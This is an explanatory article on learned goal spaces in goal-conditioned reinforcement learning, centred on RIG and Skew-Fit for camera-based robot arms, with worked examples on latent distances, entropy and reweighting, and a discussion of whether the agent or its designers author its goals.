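# Learned goal spaces and unsupervised skill discovery: does the agent or the designer author the goals?

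## What is a goal space, and what would it mean for an agent to write its own?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In the standard form, an engineer writes one reward for one task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent practises many goals and receives one of them as an extra input at the start of each attempt. The agent's goal space is the set of goals it can represent and choose among. Engineers usually write this space by hand, but since the late 2010s some methods have had the agent learn it from its own experience, so a robot can spend hours practising goals that nobody listed for it. Researchers often describe such agents as setting their own goals. Whether that description is right depends on what the agent learns and what its designers decided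 before it started.

### A robot arm, a puck and a camera

In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) put a Sawyer robot arm at a table with a small puck on it. The arm's hand moves within a flat rectangle parallel to the table top and can push the puck. The only information the learning program gets is pictures of the scene from a camera.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the hand and the puck. In a simulator, an engineer can read these positions as numbers, but a camera gives the agent only an image. Nair and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the image contains everything that matters for what happens next. An *action* is a command that sets the hand's velocity. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the current state into the next action. The *reward* is a number that follows each action,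 and training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. This experiment uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

If the reward favours a single spot on the table, the arm learns to push the puck only to that spot. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as a second input, so one network can learn to push the puck to many places. The reward must also depend on the goal, since a push that is good for one target is bad for another.

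### The three parts of a goal

What is a goal, in a program like this? Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define it as a pair:

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

Here $z_g$ is the *embedding*, a compact list of numbers that the policy receives as input, and $R_g$ is the *goal-conditioned reward*, the function that scores how well a state meets the goal. A goal needs both. For example, the numbers (20, 10) could stand for a place to put the puck, a place to put the hand, or a place to keep the puck away from, depending on the reward.

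A collection of goals also needs a specification of which embeddings are valid goals, meaning those with some chance of being selected. The survey calls this the *support* of the goal distribution. The embedding, reward and support can each be designed by an engineer or learned, and most of the confusion about agents that "make their own goals" comes from failing to distinguish the three.

In the hand-written case an engineer supplies all three. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated arm to push a box and to slide a puck. Their goals were target positions for the object, and the reward was 0 if the object lay within a fixed tolerance of the target and −1 if it did not. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021), which uses the same kind of simulated tasks, gives the tolerance as 5 cm. Suppose an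 engineer writes a space like this for the puck on the table:

- embedding: the target coordinates (x, y), in centimetres;
- support: x from 0 to 30 and y from 0 to 20;
- reward: 0 if the puck is within 5 cm of the target, otherwise −1.

For the goal (20, 10), a puck at (17, 14) is exactly 5 cm away and counts as a success, while one at (16, 14) is 5.7 cm away and does not.

It is easy to see what this space contains: every target position in the rectangle, and no goals about the puck's speed or the arm's final position, because the engineer left those out. The tolerance also matters, because a circle of radius 5 cm covers about 13% of the rectangle, so many targets with different coordinates are practically the same goal. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that are equivalent as far as the agent's desire goes. In the puck example, the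 engineer decides which states belong to each set.

The embedding can change while the targets and the test for reaching them stay the same. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) proposes describing a goal by its temporal distance from every other state, meaning the smallest number of steps needed to reach the goal from that state. If a low wall runs across the table, two spots a centimetre apart on either side of it have nearly the same coordinates but very different temporal distances.

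A better embedding helped less than one might expect when Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings in simulated mazes (*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*). They replaced learned temporal distances with exact ones and found no distinguishable difference in success in six of nine comparisons. The other three did not all favour the same version. They then corrupted the exact distances, in the worst case until far-off goals were ranked roughly backwards. In the large maze where they tried this, no version moved the success rate by more than 7.6 percentage points. The embedding there seems to do little more than identify the goal. But the reward in those experiments came from the benchmark, not the embedding. When the embedding also supplies the reward, changing it changes what the agent is practising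 for.

### What changes when the space comes from images

The arm with the camera is in this situation. It has no coordinates, so the natural way to state a goal is with a picture of how the table should look. The obvious reward, a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the current picture with the goal picture, works badly. A small puck that misses its target by slightly more than its own width no longer overlaps it, so the reward is about the same as for a puck at the far end of the table and gives the arm almost no indication that the puck is close.

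The remedy is to compress the pictures first. An image of 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values each contains 6,912 numbers. An encoder network reduces these to, say, four numbers, and a decoder network is trained to rebuild the picture from them. The space of these short codes is called the *latent space*. Because the code is so small, it has to keep what differs most from picture to picture, which on a bare table should mainly be the positions of the arm and the puck. The reward can then be the negative distance between the codes of the current picture and the goal picture. For example, with codes of two numbers, if the current picture has the code (0.2, 1.0) and the goal picture has (0.5, 0.6), the distance is 0.5 and the reward is −0.5. A push that changes the current code to (0.5, 0.7) raises the reward to −0.1.

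Nair and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a compressing network whose training also pulls the codes towards a distribution chosen in advance, the *prior*. Their prior is a bell curve around zero in each dimension. Because the codes roughly follow the prior, the program can draw a random code from it and use that code as a goal. This is the central idea of their method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG).

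Unlike the hand-written rectangle, this goal space has a learned code as its embedding, and no engineer has programmed in the idea of a puck or its x-coordinate. Its support is the set of codes the image model can generate, rather than a rectangle with edges in centimetres, and that set depends on the pictures the model was trained on.

Colas and colleagues class RIG's reward as pre-defined, which is true in the sense that engineers wrote the formula, "minus the distance between codes". But the codes come from a trained network, so the reward also depends on what that network learned. For example, the network might encode a large dark arm well but a small, pale puck poorly, and so give nearly the same code to pictures with the puck at opposite ends of the table. The reward would then treat those two outcomes as one goal, although nobody decided that it should. The label "pre-defined" therefore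 fits the formula but leaves out the measure of closeness, which comes partly from training.

Of the 27 entries in the survey's table of methods, 12 use a pre-defined embedding and reward, nine learn some of the embedding but keep a pre-defined reward, and six learn both. DIAYN, which rewards behaviours that a second network can tell apart, is one of those six.

### Entropy and mutual information

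These methods often use two quantities from information theory because they let an engineer ask for variety without specifying what should vary.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose the arm practises pushing the puck to each of the table's four corners a quarter of the time. The entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which corner is next. If the arm practises one corner 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. The support is all four corners in both cases, but in the second the agent rarely practises three of them.

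*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For goals $Z$ and the states $S$ that the agent reaches, it is

$$I(Z, S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the goals and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing the state. Go back to four equally likely corners. If the puck always ends up in the corner that was the goal, a glance at the table gives the goal away, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the arm gets left and right correct but near and far only by luck, one bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1. If the puck goes wherever it goes regardless of the goal, the mutual information is 0.

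Colas and colleagues point out that raising this quantity means both spreading the goals out and making it easier to tell from the outcome which goal the agent was pursuing. An engineer can write this quantity down as the *training objective*, which the whole learning process maximises, without mentioning a corner, a table or a puck.

### Choosing a goal and determining the space

An agent can pick its own goals without influencing the space they come from. An arm given the hand-written rectangle could choose each target itself, perhaps favouring regions where it has lately been improving. Colas and colleagues would call this agent autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "end"), since they apply the word to any system that selects its own goals, even when engineers have defined the embedding, the reward and the support in advance. The arm chooses whether the next target is (20, 10) or (5,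 5), but the designer has already decided that its goals concern the puck's position.

Rolf and Asada had already complained about this in 2014. They observed that designers in robotics specify both the variable the robot controls and the mechanism that selects a value for it. Some systems chose their own practice targets, but none of these determined which variable to control.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) formalize the distinction in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They call a problem first-order if every goal comes from the same goal space, and second-order if one process keeps generating new goal spaces while another generates goals inside each of them. The definition takes as given the set $\Omega$ of all possible goal spaces. In a real robot, the designer has already narrowed that set by choosing the sensors and the network. An arm with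 a camera and no microphone will never learn a space of goals about sound, and a network with four latent dimensions cannot produce a space that needs forty. Colas and colleagues similarly note that the image-based methods learn only within a bounded visual space that was there from the start.

This makes it possible to state the question of authorship with some precision. Call the *author* of a goal space the source that accounts for which goals the space contains and what counts as achieving them. For the hand-written rectangle that is the engineer, and there is little to argue about. For a learned space, write

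$$G = F(E)$$

where $E$ is the agent's experience, $F$ is the learning procedure and $G$ is the goal space that comes out. (Training also involves random numbers, which the formula leaves out.) The designers wrote $F$. In the puck experiment that meant choosing the camera as the only sensor, the type of network, the size of the code, the prior, the training objective and the distance formula. It also meant setting how strongly training pulls the codes towards the prior, a weight that Nair and colleagues put at 5 after finding that values between about 1 and 10 worked. Not every choice was so considered. Their list of settings has 18 entries, and 14 of them carry the remark that the team did not tune them.

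The designers did not write any particular goal into the program, such as a puck position to aim for during practice. The pictures in $E$ came from the arm's own movements, which were random at first and later aimed at goals that the program itself had sampled. So the agent produced part of the input to $F$, although it acted with a policy that the designers' objective had shaped.

Even if nobody specified an agent's goals by hand, they may not be the agent's own. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) separates the "needs" that a designer hardwires into a robot from the "missions" that the robot acquires by learning. But learning a mission, the paper adds, still takes guidance from some hardwired criterion, which may be implicit in the learning mechanism. $F$ can therefore reflect a designer's purpose even if no goal appears in it.

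We also can't safely conclude that the goals are the designer's just because the designer wrote $F$. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that every autonomous system starts with goals set by a designer or by evolution, and reserves the word "agent" for systems that develop new goals while pursuing those. On that view, it is normal for a designer to set the initial goals, and this doesn't settle who authors the goals that follow. Theories of autonomy differ on how much more an agent needs. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021), for instance, starts from the literal meaning of autonomy, deciding one's own rules, but settles for the weaker requirement of setting one's own goals and learning from one's own signals.

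The difficulty is that two fair comparisons between training runs point to different sources for the goal space. If the same program runs on two tables, one with a puck and one with a hinged door, the arm should end up with two different goal spaces because its experience differed. If the table and the pictures stay the same but the designer changes the training objective, the goal spaces may well differ again, this time because of the designer.

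## How does an agent imagine goals in a space learned from images?

In 2018 two groups built systems that draw their practice goals from a latent space learned from images. The experimenters supplied the images for the first system, while the second, RIG, used images produced by the robot's own movements.

### Watching first, practising later

Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, worked with exploration programs in which a robot picks a goal, tries to reach it and stores the outcome whether or not it succeeds. In all the earlier programs they knew of, an engineer had written the goal space. They replaced it with a learned one and kept the rest of the program.

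The simulated arm has seven joints and a sticky tip, so once the tip touches a ball, the ball moves with it until the movement ends. Each attempt is one complete movement, specified by 21 numbers. The first stage does not use the arm. The experimenters put the ball at 10,000 random positions in a square and make a small picture of the ball alone at each one. A compression method turns each picture into a code of two or ten numbers, and the program estimates how densely these codes fill each region of the latent space, which is the space of possible codes.

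In the second stage the encoder stays frozen. The program makes 100 random movements and stores each one with the code of the resulting picture. It then makes 5,000 more attempts. In most of them it draws a goal code from the estimated density, finds the stored movement whose result came closest to that goal, changes that movement's 21 numbers slightly at random and tries the new movement. The designers chose to measure closeness by the straight-line distance between codes.

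For comparison, Péré and colleagues ran the same program with a hand-written goal space, the ball's true coordinates. They measured how evenly the ball's final positions covered the area the arm can reach. With ten-number codes, four of the five compression methods did at least as well as the hand-written space. In one pair of example runs, the program found about 2,400 movements that shifted the ball when it used a variational autoencoder, compared with about 1,600 when it used the true coordinates. The fifth method, a variational autoencoder with a more flexible distribution over codes, did badly and rarely moved the ball.

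The variational autoencoder did better on this task with a code of ten numbers than with a code of two, which is odd because the ball has only two coordinates. Péré and colleagues attribute this to goals the arm cannot reach. The pictures show the ball anywhere in a square, but the arm can only put it inside the circle that fits in that square, so about a fifth of the pictures show impossible positions. When the program samples such a goal, the nearest stored result tends to lie at the edge of what the arm has done so far, and varying the movement that produced it pushes the edge outwards. A longer code makes impossible goals more common. They were useful here, but are much less useful in RIG.

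The learned space matched the hand-written one on a problem the experimenters had made easy. Only the ball differed from picture to picture, and it appeared equally often everywhere, so the pictures varied in the same way an engineer's coordinates would. In *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018) added a second ball that drifts at random and that the arm cannot move. To match the hand-written space again, they had to use a type of autoencoder that tends to represent each feature of the picture with a separate number, and split its code into parts so that the program could concentrate on the parts where the arm was improving. Splitting the code of an ordinary variational autoencoder made exploration worse, because each part then held only some of the information about the ball's position.

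In *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2021) showed that a robot can do without the supplied pictures. They put a real six-joint arm in an arena with a tennis ball. In one version, the program learned its codes only from pictures taken during the robot's own random movements. For the first 2,000 of its 5,000 attempts, the robot had no goal space and discovered new ball positions at the same rate as one that always moved at random. The rate clearly rose once it began to practise goals from the learned space.

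### RIG, one step at a time

RIG also starts from the robot's own pictures, but it trains a policy that reacts to the camera at every step instead of looking up whole movements. Nair and colleagues first let the arm move at random and saved pictures from the camera, 10,000 for most of their simulated tasks and 100 for the simplest, in which the arm only has to move its hand to a given place.

The program then trains the image model, a β-VAE, on these pictures. For a picture $s$, the encoder outputs a bell curve in each latent dimension, with a mean $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$. The decoder tries to rebuild the picture from a code $z$ drawn from those curves. Training maximises

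$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s)}[\log p(s \mid z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original picture, so it rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a penalty. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curves $q(z \mid s)$ are from the prior $p(z)$, which has mean 0 and width 1 in every dimension. For one dimension it equals

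$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

If the encoder leaves a dimension at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every picture, that dimension carries no information and adds no penalty. If it uses the dimension to record a detail, with say $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the divergence is about 0.82. At RIG's setting of $\beta = 5$ the penalty is then about 4.1, and recording the detail improves the training objective only if it raises the log-probability of the picture by more than that. The designers' choice of $\beta$ therefore sets how much a detail must raise the log-probability to be worth recording, and a feature that changes few pixels may not raise it enough.

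After training, the program uses the mean $\mu$ as the code of a picture. The codes never follow the prior exactly, so the program fits a bell curve to them, with a separate centre and width for each dimension, and draws goals from that curve. Suppose the codes in one dimension centre on 0.5 with a width of 0.3. About 60% of draws from the original prior would land more than two widths from that centre, where there are hardly any training pictures, compared with about 5% of draws from the fitted curve.

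At the start of each practice attempt, the program draws a goal code $z_g$ and passes it to the policy, together with the code of the current picture. The policy outputs an action, and the program adds some noise to it so that the arm also tries other movements. None of these steps requires a picture of the goal, although the decoder could produce one. After each action, the program stores the action, the pictures from before and after it, and the goal.

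The reward for a step is

$$r = -\lVert z' - z_g \rVert$$

where $z'$ is the code of the picture after the action. Suppose a push changes the code from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.6, −0.1) while the goal is $z_g$ = (1.0, 0.2). The remaining differences are 0.4 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.5 and the reward is −0.5. Before the push the distance was about 0.61, so the push helped.

The program trains a second network, the *Q-function*, to estimate the total future reward of taking an action in a given state with a given goal, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The Q-function's training targets use its own estimates for later states. If it estimates the best continuation after this push at −3.0, the new target for the push is −0.5 + 0.99 × (−3.0) = −3.47.

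The same push can teach the network about other goals, because its physical effect did not depend on the goal and the program can compute the reward for any goal. If the new goal is (0.6, 0.5), the distance after the push is 0.6 and the reward is −0.6. The distance before the push was about 0.45, so for this goal the push was a mistake. Nair and colleagues call this replacement of goals relabelling. They draw half of the training goals from the fitted prior. The other half are states that the arm reached later in the same attempt, as in hindsight experience replay. One hour of robot time can therefore train the network on far more goals than the arm attempted.

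As the policy improves, the arm gets into situations that are missing from the first set of pictures, and the encoder may give them arbitrary codes. The program therefore periodically retrains the image model on a mixture of old and new pictures. This changes the goal space during practice, so a goal stored as (1.0, 0.2) may stand for a slightly different scene after retraining.

This training prepares the agent for goals that someone else will choose. Nair and colleagues note on their project page that, in testing, goals come from the environment instead of the image model. A person supplies a picture, the encoder turns it into a code and the policy pursues it. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) replaces the picture with words. It trains another network on top of a latent space learned with RIG's method, to turn an instruction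 such as "move the blue puck north" into a code for the arm to reach. In both cases, a person picks the goal from a learned space.

### How well the arm learned

Nair and colleagues compared RIG with three earlier approaches in simulation. One measured distance between the codes of an ordinary autoencoder, another used a different kind of autoencoder designed for images, and the third applied hindsight experience replay directly to pixels. None had a way to choose practice goals, so Nair and colleagues gave them real images from the same distribution as the test goals. This was a considerable advantage over RIG, which had to practise with codes from its own model, but RIG still brought the arm and the objects closer to their targets.

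Nair and colleagues also trained an "oracle", a policy that receives the true positions of everything as numbers. RIG came close to the oracle on reaching and pushing, and outperformed it with two pucks on the table. They suspect that the reward based on true positions has *local minima* in the two-puck task, where the arm gets stuck because every small change makes the reward worse. If so, a reward that an engineer writes using exact positions can be worse than one computed from a learned code.

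On the real Sawyer arm, RIG needed about 10,000 steps, or an hour, to learn to reach, and about 25,000 to learn to push the puck. In 15 test pushes, the puck ended 4.5 cm from its target on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. With hindsight experience replay on pixels, the average was 14.9 cm. The team measured these distances by hand on the table, which matters because the program could have learned to match codes very well without getting the puck near its target.

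On the simulated pushing task, RIG did much better when it relabelled with both kinds of goal than with either kind alone, and it did worst with no relabelling. It also learned faster with a reward based on latent distance than with one that compared pixels. In another test, Nair and colleagues dropped the initial set of pictures and trained the image model every 3,000 steps on the images the policy had encountered so far. The arm still learned to push, although on a version of the task with a smaller target area. So the goal space can develop during practice and doesn't have to exist beforehand.

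They also trained the arm with two pucks, and its performance did not drop when they tested it with none, one or two. An engineer who writes goals as a list of coordinates has to decide in advance how many objects to include, but an image has the same number of pixels however many pucks it shows.

### What RIG learns and what its designers supply

The three parts of a goal space, the embedding, the support and the reward, each turn out to be a mixture in RIG.

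| Part | What training determines | What the designers supply |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | which pictures get similar codes | the camera, the network, the length of the code, the loss and β |
| Support | the centre and width of the distribution in each dimension, and the scene each code stands for | the family of distributions: a bell curve with independent dimensions |
| Reward | how far apart two scenes count as being, through the encoder | the formula: minus the straight-line distance |
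| Training pictures | the later ones, through what the policy has learned to do | the random policy that collects the first ones |

The embedding is the most thoroughly learned of these, while the support is learned in a looser sense. Training determines what each code depicts and which codes come up often enough for the arm to practise them, but every code is a possible goal because a bell curve gives each one some probability. This doesn't settle how far such goals can go beyond what the camera has already recorded.

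The designers' own idea of success appears nowhere in the training signal, but it influenced the goal space through their choice of reward formula. They considered a more principled formula that divides the difference in each dimension by the encoder's width $\sigma$, giving more weight to features that the encoder pins down precisely. This version corresponds to the probability of the goal code given the current picture. It worked worse in practice, perhaps because very small widths produce very large penalties. For example, a difference of 0.3 counts as 3 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. The designers kept the plain distance because it brought the puck closer to its target, as measured by the puck's true position, which the arm never received.

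### Goals that the arm cannot reach

The independent dimensions in the table can produce impossible goals. In a two-number code, for example, one number might track the hand's position along a line and the other the puck's. The hand and the puck can't be in the same place, so no training image has a code that puts them there. But the program draws the two numbers separately, so it will eventually draw a pair that puts the hand inside the puck. The image model has learned what scenes look like, but its loss doesn't penalise physically impossible ones.

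In *TarGF* (2022), which is about moving objects into a desired arrangement, some of the comparison methods took their goals from a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder proposed arrangements of balls that had roughly the right shape, but many of the balls overlapped. Since two balls cannot share a position, their goals conflicted, which made those methods less efficient.

A goal can also be physically possible but unreachable in the current attempt. In the follow-up paper *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019), several of whom had worked on RIG, identify this as a key limitation of the method, which assumes that the arm can reach every state in the data at any time. They gave the simulated puck a new random colour in each attempt. RIG would then sample a goal with a red puck when only a blue one was on the table, and its policy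 never improved on the random one it started from.

The distance formula suggests why the damage was so much worse than in the experiment with the ball and the circle. A ball can always get nearer to a position outside the circle, so the attempt is still informative. The arm can't change colour, and a large colour difference makes the distance less sensitive to position. Suppose the wrong colour contributes 2.0 to the difference between the codes and the wrong position contributes 0.5. The distance is $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 2.06$. Pushing the puck exactly to the right place reduces it to 2.0, an improvement of only 0.06. With the right colour, the same push would have reduced the distance by 0.5.

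The 2019 work addressed this by encoding the first picture of each attempt separately, as context, and randomly sampling only the part of the code that describes what changes during an attempt. The imagined goals then keep the colour and shape of the object actually present. In simulation, this method performed nearly as well as the oracle. On a real arm with 20 different objects, the benefit was smaller. The median distance to the target was 14.0 cm, against 17.1 cm for RIG, over only ten attempts each and with spreads of 7 to 8 cm. The designers added the assumption that goals should not concern whatever stays fixed during an attempt, but they had the model learn from the data what stays fixed.

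In *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025) put in much more knowledge by hand. Their variant of RIG divides the code into physical variables, which describe how objects move, and variables for appearance. The decoder includes a layer of known physical relationships that training cannot alter, and training also uses labels for some of the physical variables. To choose a goal, the program draws several candidates and scores each for physical plausibility and for reachability from the current state. It then picks one with probability proportional to the product of the two scores. If three candidates have plausibility and reachability scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9), the products are 0.09, 0.40 and 0.09, so the program picks the second about 69% of the time.

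Nguyen and colleagues tested the variant on three simulated tasks. Besides RIG and the contextual version, they included Skew-Fit, a method that favours rarely seen states as goals. These are their final distances between the object, or the hand in the reaching task, and its target:

| Method | Pushing | Reaching | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed RIG | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.163 |
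| RIG | 0.144 | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| Contextual RIG | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.379 |
| Skew-Fit | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.258 |
| Oracle | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.160 |

The physics-informed variant beat RIG on all three tasks, by 10% on pushing, 45% on reaching and 13% on pick and place. Skew-Fit did better on pushing, although Nguyen and colleagues call the variant's result the best among the learning methods. Their learning curves show a much larger improvement over RIG on pushing, with a final distance of about 0.04 against 0.11, and it isn't clear why this differs so much from the 10% figure.

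The largest gain came in reaching, where the arm only moves itself. That is a little awkward for the physical explanation, because if the trouble with RIG's goals were mainly objects that float or pass through each other, the physics should help most when the arm has to handle an object. Perhaps limits on where the arm can go matter more than collisions do, or perhaps the extra structure produces a better code. Nguyen and colleagues infer from the shorter distances that the goals are better, which fits either account.

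Engineers now directly influence which imagined goals the arm practises. They wrote friction and contact rules for pushing, gravity and grasping rules for pick and place, and joint limits for reaching. A new task would need new rules, and Péré and colleagues had hoped to avoid this kind of hand-crafting by learning the goal space.

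## How does Skew-Fit steer goals towards rarely seen states?

Most of the goals RIG imagines would be alike even if they were all physically possible. RIG fits its goal distribution to pictures it has already collected, so it mostly imagines common situations. If the arm rarely touches a door, nearly all the pictures show the door closed. Nearly all the imagined goals then show it closed too, and practising them produces more of the same pictures. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "rich get richer" problem.

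*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) gives rare pictures more weight when retraining the image model, so that rare states come up more often as goals. The same six researchers had built RIG two years earlier.

### Diverse goals that the agent can reach

An agent preparing for unknown tasks should end up in as many different states as possible, which means a high entropy $H(S)$. Its final state should also be predictable from the goal, which means a low $H(S \mid G)$, because a policy that just wanders could reach many states without anyone being able to direct it to a particular one. The difference, $H(S) - H(S \mid G)$, is the mutual information between states and goals.

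The joint entropy of states and goals can be split in two ways, as $H(S) + H(G \mid S)$ or as $H(G) + H(S \mid G)$. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

$$I(S;G) = H(S) - H(S \mid G) = H(G) - H(G \mid S)$$

The right-hand side is easier to work with, because the program chooses goals directly but influences states only through its policy. Maximising it requires the program both to set diverse goals and to learn to reach them. The mutual information is 0 if the arm ignores its goals. It is also 0 if the arm always practises reaching the same corner of the table, even if it always succeeds, because then $H(G) = 0$.

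Ordinary goal-conditioned training satisfies the second instruction, because if a policy always reaches its goal, the state it reaches shows what the goal was. Pong and colleagues use RIG for this, with its latent-distance reward. The first instruction is harder to satisfy. The most diverse distribution is uniform over all valid states, but nobody can write down the set of valid camera images, and almost any random array of pixel values is noise. The program therefore has to work from the states it has visited.

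### Reweighting the past

Skew-Fit repeats four steps:

1. Draw goals from the current generative model $q_t$, pursue them and collect the states that result.
2. Give each collected state $s$ the weight $q_t(s)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a negative number that the designers choose.
3. Resample the collected states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit the next model, $q_{t+1}$, to the resampled states.

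The weights come from a standard statistical correction. If the agent visits a state with probability $p(s)$, weighting each visit by $1/p(s)$ exactly cancels the differences in frequency. Computing $p(s)$ would require an accurate model of the physics and the policy, so Skew-Fit uses its own estimate, $q_t(s)$, instead. With $\alpha = -1$ it applies the full correction, and with $\alpha = 0$ it applies none.

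Suppose the door is closed in 90% of the pictures, ajar in 9% and wide open in 1%. Suppose also that each position counts as a single state and that the model has estimated the frequencies exactly. A state's new share is proportional to its frequency times its weight. With $\alpha = -1$, this product is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the wide-open door, and it is also 1 for the other two states. With $\alpha = -0.5$, the products are the square roots of the frequencies, about 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1.

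| Door | Share of visits | Share after $\alpha = -1$ | Share after $\alpha = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 90% | 33% | 70% |
| Ajar | 9% | 33% | 22% |
| Wide open | 1% | 33% | 7% |
| Entropy | 0.52 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.12 bits |

The full correction is riskier when the model is wrong. If the model estimates the open door's share at 0.1% instead of 1%, and the closed door's share correspondingly higher, then $\alpha = -1$ gives the open door 83% of the resampled pictures. With $\alpha = -0.5$ it gets about 20%. Pong and colleagues describe intermediate values as a compromise between increasing entropy quickly and limiting reliance on uncertain estimates. They used −1 for pushing and picking up objects and −0.5 for doors. They also trained the image model without reweighting at first, because its early density estimates were too inaccurate to be useful.

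The Skew-Fit paper also tested reweighting separately. It trained image models on simulated door pictures, most of which showed the door closed, then tested them on a balanced set. Reweighting removed about four fifths of the gap between a model trained normally on the unbalanced pictures and one trained on balanced pictures.

### How new states get in

A fourth state might have the door folded right back against the wall, which the arm has never seen. Skew-Fit can't give this state a share at any value of $\alpha$, because there are no pictures of it to resample. In most of their experiments, Pong and colleagues picked goals from the reweighted store of past states rather than drawing them from the generative model. Drawing from the model helps only to a limited extent, because, as Colas and colleagues observe, goals from such models stay within the region spanned by earlier goals in the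 representation space.

The agent reaches new states because its policy is imprecise. The policy chooses actions partly at random, so an arm trying to leave the door ajar will sometimes pull too far. If the arm practises that goal a third of the time instead of 9%, it has almost four times as many chances to pull too far. The first picture of the folded-back door will probably have a very low density under the model, and so a large weight in the next round.

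Pong and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulated space of four rooms, 11 units across, with a policy that reached its goals almost perfectly. Its random error had a standard deviation of 0.06 units, far too small for it to reach the other rooms by accident. Without reweighting, the goals stayed near the start, but with $\alpha = -1$ they gradually moved outwards until they covered all four rooms almost evenly.

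Sampling goals uniformly over the explored area can be a slow way to expand it. Pitis and colleagues point out that most of these goals lie in the area's interior. In a disc, for example, only 19% fall in the outer tenth of the radius. Their agent considers 100 past states and picks the one with the lowest density as its goal. Once it gets there, it acts more randomly to explore further. In a simulated maze, it reached the far corner after about 2,000 attempts, while a version with Skew-Fit's kind of uniform sampling hadn't solved the maze after a million steps. Both used the agent's position as the goal, so this doesn't show how the two would compare on camera images.

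A rare state can also be a poor place to explore from. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, give the example of a dead end in a maze. They also note that a half-trained policy often fails to reach a rare goal and ends up somewhere familiar. Their program uses a learned model of the world to predict where the policy would end up if given each candidate goal, and how much it could discover from there. It may then choose a physically impossible goal if attempting it would take the agent somewhere useful.

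### What the theorem establishes

Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated reweighting makes the goal distribution uniform over the valid states. The simplest case assumes that the model is exact and that each round's visits match the previous round's reweighted distribution. Then

$$p_{t+1}(s) \propto p_t(s)^{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = -0.5$, each round replaces the ratio between any two states' frequencies with its square root. The closed door starts out 90 times as common as the open one. It is about 9.5 times as common after one round, 3.1 times after two, and 1.004 times after ten.

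The more general result needs these assumptions:

- The valid states form a fixed, bounded set, although the agent doesn't have to know what it is.
- Each round supplies unlimited samples, and every valid state has some chance of appearing. A policy that sometimes acts at random can meet the second condition if every state is reachable from every other.
- The states the agent reaches are at least as spread out as its goals, which rules out a policy that ignores the goal and stays put.
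- The policy and the model-fitting behave smoothly, so that a small change in their input distribution produces a small change in the output.
- The model's log-density is positively correlated with the true one, though it need not be exact.

If the last condition holds, reweighting raises the entropy as long as $\alpha$ is close enough to zero. The entropy then rises every round unless the distribution is already uniform. It can't exceed the uniform distribution's entropy, and smoothness prevents it from levelling off below that.

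How close $\alpha$ must be to zero may change from round to round, and the proof doesn't give one value that always works. In one experiment, Pong and colleagues used $\alpha = -2.5$, well outside the range from −1 to 0 that the simple case covers. In the door example, that value would give the rarest state 96% of the goals. So the theorem is better read as an explanation of why reweighting should help than as a guarantee about any particular robot.

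In the limit, the starting frequencies make no difference to the distribution of goals, provided none of them is zero. Suppose one arm spends its first hour pulling at the door and an identical arm spends it waving in the air. Under the theorem's assumptions, both end up with the same distribution of goals. In the notation $G = F(E)$, this part of $G$ no longer depends on the agent's particular experience $E$. It depends only on the designers' procedure $F$ and the set of valid states, which is determined by the robot and its surroundings. This weakens the argument that the agent authors its goals because they grew out of its own past.

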